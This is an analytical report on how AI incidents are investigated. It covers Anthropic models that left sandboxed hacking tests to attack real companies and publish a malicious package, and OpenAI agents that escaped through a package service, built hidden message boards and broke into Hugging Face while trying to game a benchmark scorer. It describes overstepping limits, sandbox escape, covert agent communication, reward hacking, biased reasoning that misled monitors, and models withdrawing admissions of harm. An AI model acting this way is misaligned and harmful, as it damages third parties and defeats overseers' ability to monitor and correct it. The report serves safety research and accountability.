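- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
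- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs.
- An internal research model lost its target when a machine shut down automatically. It broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped when it recognised the company as real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by accident. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

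The last of these dated from January 2026. The July review missed it because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, overlooked a batch. Staff found the batch in August while collecting material for an upcoming inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to show how reliable the search is. A search that missed a quarter of all incidents would still find all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴).

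The larger change was in the causes, where Anthropic now identified two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a readiness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

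The revision also changed which case looked worst. In July, Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 intrusion the most serious in its impact, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). In September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5, whose behaviour had looked like an honest mistake when investigators took its reasoning at face value.

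### What the models wrote and how they answered questions

Reading a model's chain of thought is the easiest method, and the July account relied on it. It can show what reasons a model wrote down before an action, but not that those reasons caused the action.

To check Mythos 5's written reasons, Anthropic took the results the model had received from the computers it contacted and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described only 1% that way. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and ignored the question for the rest. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in the incident changed how it interpreted the results.

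Some of that gap may be reasonable. The fresh copies saw each result without the earlier context, whereas Mythos 5 had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, and that deserved some weight. But a strong starting assumption should weaken as evidence against it builds up. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that it is in a simulation, and each clue is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the clues are independent, seven of them turn odds of 99 to 1 for a simulation into 128 to 99 for the real internet. The clues here weren't fully independent, since a good simulation would reproduce many of them together, but Mythos 5 received far more than seven and barely reconsidered.

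The written reasoning could mislead software as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to that reasoning, and about 50% when it had only the actions and their results.

Investigators can also question a model. They cut the transcript off at a chosen point, insert a question from a human and collect many answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan to publish the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged possible real-world effects. By the time it published the package, almost none did. It admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note (27% of the time, against 13% otherwise). When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

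These answers show that the model's statements depended on more than the evidence, but not which statement, if any, correctly described what caused its behaviour during the incident. Anthropic found that the wording of a question changed the answers, and some of its questions were leading. For example, researchers told the internal research model that it had explained away the evidence that its surroundings were real, then asked whether that was biased. Every answer at least partly agreed that it was. A model that tends to agree with people might say this even if it had weighed the evidence fairly. To check for this, the researchers would need to put the same accusation to a model that had weighed the evidence fairly.

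### Rerunning part of an incident

Resampling comes closest to the counterfactual test. Researchers return to a point in the transcript, change one thing, let the model continue many times and count how often it takes the harmful action.

Anthropic added signs that the internet was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If a false belief had been driving the behaviour, weakening the belief should have made the behaviour less common. The July explanation fails this test, at least for Mythos 5 at that point. Only an explicit statement that the computer was live on the public internet ended the model's attempts by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way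 to carry out the plan in 22% of continuations.

The same method gave a different answer for Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company. Evidence that the company had existed for years barely reduced how often the model engaged the target, from about 69% of continuations to 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and an instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that it had permission, which suggests that it needs a different fix from Mythos 5.

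Researchers also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time after three further turns of its own work. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

Resampling made it less reassuring that the internal research model had stopped its attack on its own. When researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of attempts. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If the chances were not independent, it might have continued much longer. Anthropic doesn't know which case is more likely.

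In another test, researchers gave this model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. It used the command every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The lack of a way to give up is therefore a good candidate for a contributing factor under ICAO's definition, and so is the lack of information in the prompts about which systems were in scope. Investigators can identify both without a theory of the model's beliefs, and both are easy to correct.

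Resampling has limits as evidence. The model still sees its earlier actions, so a reckless start can influence every continuation, and another model has to simulate the replies from outside computers. Even a perfect rerun would show only which conditions in the test affected the model's behaviour, not how training had made it respond that way.

### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic used two tools to interpret them. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph explaining them. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

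Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder produced an explanation indicating that the surroundings were real. The template lens found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. Both results are consistent with the model having doubts it did not write down.

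The autoencoder's explanations are weak evidence for this, as Anthropic acknowledges. They can contain false details, and it would help to know how often the autoencoder gives the same explanation when a model really is in a simulation. Some explanations described Mythos 5 as building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so they may only have described the text.

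Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This is a little surprising, since both depend on the model reporting honestly and one of them had misled the company in July. Resampling seems to deserve more weight, at least where researchers compare the same model with and without a single change.

### The search of the training runs

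Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning but "could not identify a single root cause". It focused on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Each type of task, with its scoring, is called an environment.

Researchers used AI classifiers to search the training records for mild biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed. This reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's attempts early in training and 2.0% late in training. They also searched for cases in which the model excused reckless or dishonest acts because its surroundings were simulated. These made up about 0.025% of Mythos 5's attempts, mostly in tasks using mock websites where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. These cases closely resemble the incidents, except that in training the model was right that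 its surroundings were simulated.

Because neither behaviour became more common during training, Anthropic concluded that its environments did not directly encourage biased reasoning. This conclusion is reasonable but limited, because a model can learn one habit in training and show a related one elsewhere, as Anthropic itself has found with reward hacking. The classifiers would also miss anything that the model didn't write down. Late in training, Opus 5 made the simulation excuse more often than Mythos 5 (in 0.21% of attempts at related tasks, compared with 0.14%), yet it later behaved much better, which is evidence against a simple link with the mock websites.

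To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope. It counted runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system. In separate scenarios, an AI grader scored biased reasoning from 1, the best, to 10:

| Model | Runs with severely harmful action | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 4.5–4.7 |
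| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 4.5–4.7 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | about 4 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | about 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | about 1.6 |

Anthropic emphasises that its newest models acted harmfully much less often than Mythos 5, at roughly 30% against 80%. But Opus 4.7, an older model, did better still, acting harmfully about a quarter as often as Mythos 5 despite a slightly worse score for biased reasoning. Biased reasoning, as measured here, therefore can't fully explain why Mythos 5 did worse. The harmful-action rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models that called the exercise a simulation were correct, so it can't show what they would do on the real internet.

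Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left a few environments out of Mythos 5's training, and thinks this likely contributed to the model's misalignment. In these environments the task was impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting that. The company had trained one version with them and a second without them, which was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

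It supports this with an experiment in which researchers took a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and continued training it with a wider set of these alignment environments. The new copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, which came from the same checkpoint.

This is good evidence for the remedy but weaker evidence about the cause, because the researchers added a wider set than the one Anthropic had left out. The wider set could have fixed the behaviour even if leaving out the narrower one did not cause it. The two versions also differed in the penalty for questions, and a model that has learned not to ask might be less likely to check whether it has permission. Anthropic's word "likely" seems right for the decision as a contributing factor. As with OpenAI's sycophantic update, an investigator who looked only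 at the model would have missed a choice about what to release.

### Misconfiguration and misalignment in one report

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is about as certain as a counterfactual claim can be, but it doesn't explain why the models, once connected, attacked systems that they had reason to think were real or that they had no permission to enter.

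Mackie's causal field helps to separate the two claims. The open connection explains how these runs differed from a properly isolated test, but it explains much less about how they differed from other tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs of that kind and found intrusions in six, or one in about 23,500. Those runs may not all have had the same error, and in many the model may have had no reason to look beyond its target. But an investigator still has to explain what was different about the six. Candidates include unreachable targets, a coincidence of names and the models themselves.

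Resampling with other models also helps here. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to go ahead every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time, even though the connection was open for all three. Switching models didn't always have the same effect, though. At the decisive point in the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined.

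An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is even harder to attribute to a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Better isolation of Irregular's environments would not have prevented those actions.

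Both statements therefore belong in one report, and the September assessment includes them. It calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" and the misaligned behaviour a second failure that the error exposed. "Proximate" is an odd word for the error, because the models' actions immediately preceded the harm, while the open connection was already in place. The phrase can also lead readers to treat the connection as the main cause, which the rest of the assessment warns against.

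A better ranking would depend on the decision. Someone running a hacking test next week would put isolation first, because it is quick, cheap and works whatever the model has learned. The misalignment matters more in deciding whether to release the model, because customers will connect it to the internet on purpose. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its released models have extra safeguards. The ATSB judges future risk separately from past contribution, which would suit this case. The report could list both as contributing factors, call the effect of isolation virtually certain, and grade the misalignment as the more serious problem for future models.

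### METR's call for independent investigations

METR wants people outside the companies to lead inquiries of this kind, or at least to review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones thoroughly. Investigators would mainly ask which "motives" led to the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. In practice, a motive would have to be a learned tendency that explains what a model does across many situations, since investigators have no other way to identify one.

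METR's questions about root causes go further than most post-incident reports. METR asks whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data with classifiers. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower early inquiries could publish the basic facts sooner. An early inquiry would have suited Anthropic in July, if its report had given the facts about the connection and left open what the models believed.

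METR bases its case for a standing system partly on its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. The Decoder reports that the paper documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by leaving a sandbox, inventing results or hiding what they had done. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the incidents came from public reports, private disclosures by companies and cheating in METR's own tests. Nobody can calculate a rate of such incidents from this collection, because companies chose what to disclose and some tests were unusually hard.

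Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or make it look finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. Anthropic's incidents fit this pattern well. Two of the models had lost their targets, and Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 actions failing to find the flag before it turned to the real company.

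By 9 September, METR had agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. Eight weeks from that date ended on 4 November, but METR appears to have published no findings on the incidents by 4 December 2026. Two of its other publications do not report on this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on that August risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the speed of the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the incident inquiry. METR's earlier inquiry at OpenAI cannot substitute for the missing findings, because incidents from training were out of scope, according to METR's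 text as reposted by beSpacific (2026). The only detailed explanation of the four incidents so far comes from Anthropic, which trained the models.

### What would establish a training cause

METR suggests ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train again and see what changes. For Mythos 5, they could return to an early checkpoint and repeat the rest of the training without the flawed mock-website tasks. If nothing else in the training had changed and the new model no longer excused harmful acts as simulated, those tasks would be a cause of the behaviour.

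One new model would not be enough, because two training runs with the same data can produce different behaviour. Even if the tasks had no effect, the model trained without them would do better about half the time. If researchers trained three models with the tasks and three without, the chance that the three without would all do best by luck is 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three models from six. Testing each model thousands of times is no substitute for more training runs, since it only measures the same few models more precisely.

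Investigators can also test a suspected cause by adding it to a model that lacks it. Anthropic did something similar with a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, that version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did. The result shows that training a model to reward hack can lead to such an attack, but it doesn't show that reward hacking caused Mythos 5's own incident, because Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that didn't attack.

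Removing one suspected cause at a time can also fail, just as closing only one of the retailer's two routes would not have saved its records. If the flawed tasks and the penalty for questions could each produce the behaviour, it would remain after removing either one. Testing every combination of these two and a third suspected cause, the missing alignment environments, would mean training eight models, or 24 with three runs of each. That is probably too expensive with the largest models. Researchers could use smaller models, but these may not develop the same fault. Starting from a late checkpoint is also cheaper, but it can't test any cause from earlier in training.

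A simulated exercise can't fully distinguish a model that is reckless on the real internet from one that correctly recognises a simulation, so researchers should also resample the new models from the points in the real transcripts where the harm began. They should predict beforehand how much each change will reduce the harmful actions, because with many suspected causes and many measures, at least one measure will improve by chance.

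If Anthropic has kept version one of Mythos 5, it could test that version, without any new training, in the exercise where the released model acted harmfully in 82% of runs. A rate near 30% would strongly support the view that the changes between the versions mattered, though it would not separate the effect of the missing environments from that of the penalty for questions. A rate near 80% would mean that the company should look for the main cause elsewhere.

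## How the boundary of an investigation decides its causes: the Hugging Face attack

The outside researchers who examined an attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 could not test how training had shaped the agents, because training was not part of their investigation. Several organisations reported on the attack and gave different causes, largely because they had looked at different dates, systems and decisions.

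### The attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got onto the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, and they also used that service to leave each other messages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and took credentials, private data and source code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly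 available, did some of it.

### What each organisation gave as the cause

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company fixed "the root vulnerability", meaning the flaws in its dataset processing that had let the intruder in. The company also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend, so slow alerts may have contributed, though Hugging Face did not say so.

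Hugging Face published its fuller postmortem on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying it recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face cited OpenAI's notice when it described how the agents had reached a position to attack from. It had logs of what the agents did, but OpenAI held the records of how they had left its sandbox. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, praised the postmortem's detail but was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how the agents got out.

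In its first notice, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. It did not mention the message board or any earlier warnings.

OpenAI published two longer accounts on 26 August. The technical report attributed the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), named four patterns of misalignment that had contributed: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It added that OpenAI's tests had lacked the safeguards and monitoring the company used elsewhere, and that weaknesses in its response to early warnings had also contributed.

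Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They concentrated on the agents, and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack.

In the table below, "named" means the writers present a factor as having contributed, and "implied" means they describe it without saying it contributed. Hugging Face's entries come from its disclosure because the later postmortem mainly reconstructs the intruder's actions.

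| Factor | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI notice, 21 July | OpenAI technical report | OpenAI post, 26 August | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Absent | Absent | Named | Named | Named |
| Persistence | Absent | Named | Named | Named | Implied |
| Reward hacking | Absent | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Unauthorised communication | Absent | Absent | Named | Named | Named |
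| Goals taken from other agents | Absent | Absent | Named | Named | Named |
| Unknown software flaws | Named (its own) | Named | Named | Named | Implied |
| Shared credentials | Absent | Absent | Named | Implied | Implied (a shared service) |
| Warnings missed in May and June | Absent | Absent | Implied | Named | Absent (out of scope) |
| Absent monitoring | Implied (its own alerts) | Implied | Named | Named | Absent (out of scope) |

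Whether the shared credentials count as a cause depends on how far back an inquiry looks. Many agents used the same login for the package service, and they built their message board with it in May. OpenAI withdrew that login on 5 and 6 July, but the agents built another board without it. An investigator who looked only at events from 7 July could therefore dismiss the login as irrelevant. One who started with the events in May would find that the login had helped agents develop a habit during training, which the research model may have carried into July. Under the ATSB's definition, a condition can contribute by bringing about another contributing factor, so the login would count as a contributing factor if that link is probable.

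### Critics of the first notice

In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's notice publicity first and an admission second. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports calls for a fuller account, including an explanation of how the model had rationalised what it did. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for details that others in the industry could study.

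OpenAI's notice was short because its review had not finished. In it, OpenAI said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what models could now do, which is a good reason to publish early.

OpenAI's statement that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally" was misleading. According to its technical report, the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and concerned later activity against OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says that this later activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and it reports no alert of its own during that attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

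### Rare, or repeated since May

OpenAI's "confluence" consisted of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that led other agents away from their goals. According to its chronology, all three had appeared in training two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent received an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. It worked on the task at length and tried but failed to get internet access. On 12 May another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a missing file, and other agents began finding such notes the next day. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. That day, agents in an unrelated workload used exposed login tokens to write to Hugging Face's platform, though OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

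OpenAI erased the board by rebuilding the package service on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained while the earlier board was in use. It also found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply over one of the model's training runs.

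"Confluence" suggests separate events that happened to meet, but these conditions were connected. An agent with an impossible task can't finish, so it keeps working, and the longer it works, the more likely it is to find the board and read other agents' messages. Suppose that each of the three conditions has a 10% chance of occurring. If they are independent, they coincide in one run in 1,000. If an impossible task raises the chance of long persistence to 50%, and long persistence raises the chance of joining the board to 50%, they coincide in

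0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025,

or one run in 40.

The number of agents matters too, because behavior that is rare for each agent can still be likely to occur in a large test. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and that one of them started the board that the attackers mainly used. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents would do so is about 86% (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰).

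OpenAI's phrase "rare and unexpected" fits the severity of the outcome better. On 28 July, the company said it had found no other activity by its models on the same scale. But an engineer who reads the phrase might conclude that a repeat is unlikely, and the events of May and June suggest otherwise.

### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of them instead wanted information from Hugging Face about how the automated scorer worked.

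Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving their tasks. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would check how they obtained each flag. They then spent days looking for a way to make a false solution pass.

To study motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several reasons:

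| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis picked one main reason for each agent, about 60% had joined for the scorer and about 30% for solutions or other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent that had a flag but no valid way of getting it could have wanted a worked solution to satisfy the scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the classifying, was also one of the models in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues worried that it described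 the agents too charitably.

The model's written reasons may not be what drove its behaviour, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. Wijk and colleagues could not check the reasons by resampling, because OpenAI had closed off access to the research model.

OpenAI's post partly supports them. It says that most agents already had the correct flag, and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they thought the scorer would check. But it also describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Someone who reads only the technical report would get only that simpler explanation.

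The fix depends on which explanation is right. If the agents were looking for answers, OpenAI could keep solutions out of their reach, though this would have done little here because the agents could already produce the flags. If they were trying to satisfy a scorer, rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible would help more. OpenAI says it is now doing this more widely.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained a flag. OpenAI's version did not, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. Their mistake is a plausible contributing factor, because agents that knew how the scorer worked would have had less reason to attack anyone. But correcting only this mistake would have been a bad repair, because OpenAI would then have recorded false successes on a test of how dangerous its models are.

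### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from those 198. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as any other task:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

These counts are strong evidence that unsolved tasks drove agents to the board, but they don't establish what would have happened without those tasks. Agents working on the other 700 tasks also discussed some of them, and one of those agents might eventually have started a board. OpenAI could test this by rerunning the benchmark in a secure environment without the 198 tasks.

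A task that was never solved also isn't necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of its programs can't be exploited in the intended way. That would be at least 269 tasks, 71 more than OpenAI's 198. The estimate may be too high. Models may also have obtained correct flags for some impossible tasks by other routes, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

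OpenAI's other two figures are its own counterfactual estimates, and checking its technical report was outside Wijk and colleagues' scope. In a new test built after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. The size of this reduction is uncertain because OpenAI called related experiments preliminary and gave no range of results. OpenAI also did not name the model it tested, so the figure may not apply to the research model that led the attack.

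Even a true hundredfold drop might not have prevented the attack. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, about seven of the 700 would have remained. There might have been even fewer, because most agents joined only after others had built the board and found a way in. But the damage might not have fallen as much as the number of attackers, because one successful agent can do a great deal of harm.

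OpenAI's remaining estimate is that its current system for monitoring models' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI didn't have this version of the system in July. During its investigation, it used hindsight to make the monitoring better at spotting the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how well the new system works than of what OpenAI lost by not using the old one.

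OpenAI says the safeguards were missing because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. This is a good reason to switch off software that blocks hacking requests, but it does not explain the lack of monitoring, because monitoring can alert staff without stopping an agent from attacking its assigned target. OpenAI's other explanation is that it had concentrated its monitoring on agents that write code inside the company and paid less attention to research tests.

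### Where each inquiry stopped

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen used the term "stop rules" for the practical reasons investigators stop searching for causes. They may run out of information, reach a familiar event that seems a good enough explanation, or find something they know how to fix. They often follow these rules without noticing.

Hugging Face's disclosure fits two of his reasons. The company did not know who was behind the attack, and it had found flaws that it could fix. Calling those flaws the root cause made sense for a company securing its own systems. For OpenAI, they came closer to the end of the sequence of events, because its agents had already left their sandbox when they found the flaws.

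OpenAI's first notice gave only a familiar explanation, that the model was too intent on its goal. The August reports also examined training, where OpenAI found that models had been rewarded for probing their surroundings. They examined staff decisions less thoroughly, recording that staff let a test continue after an alert in June but not explaining why.

Wijk and colleagues had a written rule for where their investigation would stop before they began. OpenAI set the dates from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked them to include the question of whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how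 OpenAI investigated and planned to prevent a repeat.

An openly stated stop rule is better than a hidden one, because readers can see which causes the investigators could not have found. The stop rule in this case also made a quick inquiry possible. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and could not also have examined the company's management in that time.

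After studying eight manuals for accident investigators, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel summed up a related problem as "what you look for is what you find". Each manual is based on a view of how accidents happen, and its users tend to find causes that match it. In this case, Hugging Face searched records of the intruder's actions and found how the intruder got in. OpenAI's security staff found flaws and weak barriers, while its alignment researchers searched the models' reasoning and found misalignment. Wijk and colleagues searched the message board and found an organised group with coordinators, assignments and shared tools. These findings are compatible, but readers who each had only one of them would give different answers about what caused the attack.

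The choice of evidence had a similar effect within a single inquiry. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main board, some of which were in the first set. Wijk and colleagues say that the return visits deepened their understanding substantially and led them to revise the report. With the larger set, they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was part of the name of an agent that had directed much of the work on deceiving the scorer.

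Lundberg and his colleagues added that people fix what investigators find. Hugging Face closed the flaws and improved its alerts. OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, which closely match the factors the company named. OpenAI has promised new rules for responding to warnings but has not publicly explained why staff responded as they did under the old ones.

### The warnings before the attack

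In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym test and recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

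The package service broke down on 4 July under the agents' activity. Responders then found that someone or something had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, withdrew the shared login, blocked the routes they knew about and had a new copy running on 6 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at that point about the board or how much it mattered. Information that some staff had on 27 June apparently did not reach the people who needed it eight days later. OpenAI does not explain how this happened.

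The company's two documents of 26 August also differ on how serious this was. In the technical report, OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the post, it says that they "should have", and that weaknesses in its response contributed to the incident. By writing "should have", OpenAI admits that its response fell short, and someone who read only the longer technical report would miss that admission.

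OpenAI calculates that a better monitor would have given staff more than a day's notice, but an existing tool had already given them two weeks' notice. An alert prevents harm only if someone understands it and acts. If a monitor catches 95% of such cases and staff stop the test in half of those, the company prevents fewer than half of the attacks (0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.48). Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was false.

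Wijk and colleagues could not examine these decisions. The May observations came before the period they investigated. The alert of 27 June fell within it, but none of their seven questions covered how OpenAI's staff responded to the alert, and almost all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Their report therefore provides no evidence about whether the response was adequate.

OpenAI says its technical report focuses on technical lessons, and that it is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing. A different team may make sense for that review, since engineers who can trace an intrusion aren't necessarily good at asking why a colleague made a decision. Because the review is separate, however, the fullest account of the attack covers software flaws and model behaviour in detail but gives only a few sentences to the decisions of OpenAI's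 staff.

### What a full inquiry would cover

An inquiry with a full scope would run from at least 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the package service, until OpenAI had contained them in July. It would have to answer several questions that the published reports leave open:

- Who in OpenAI learned of the message board in May, whom did they tell, and what did they think it meant?
- What did the on-call staff know on 27 June, and did they have the authority to stop a test?
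- Who approved restarting the tests on 7 July, and what evidence did they have that the agents could no longer reach the internet?
- Who decided to run these tests without chain-of-thought monitoring, and did they know that agents would get very large budgets for tasks that might be impossible?
- Did the earlier message board and the rewards in training cause the behaviour in July, or would the research model have behaved this way anyway?
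- How long did Hugging Face's alerts take to reach someone, and why did exposed login tokens still work?
- Have other companies' agents done the same? Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards elsewhere.

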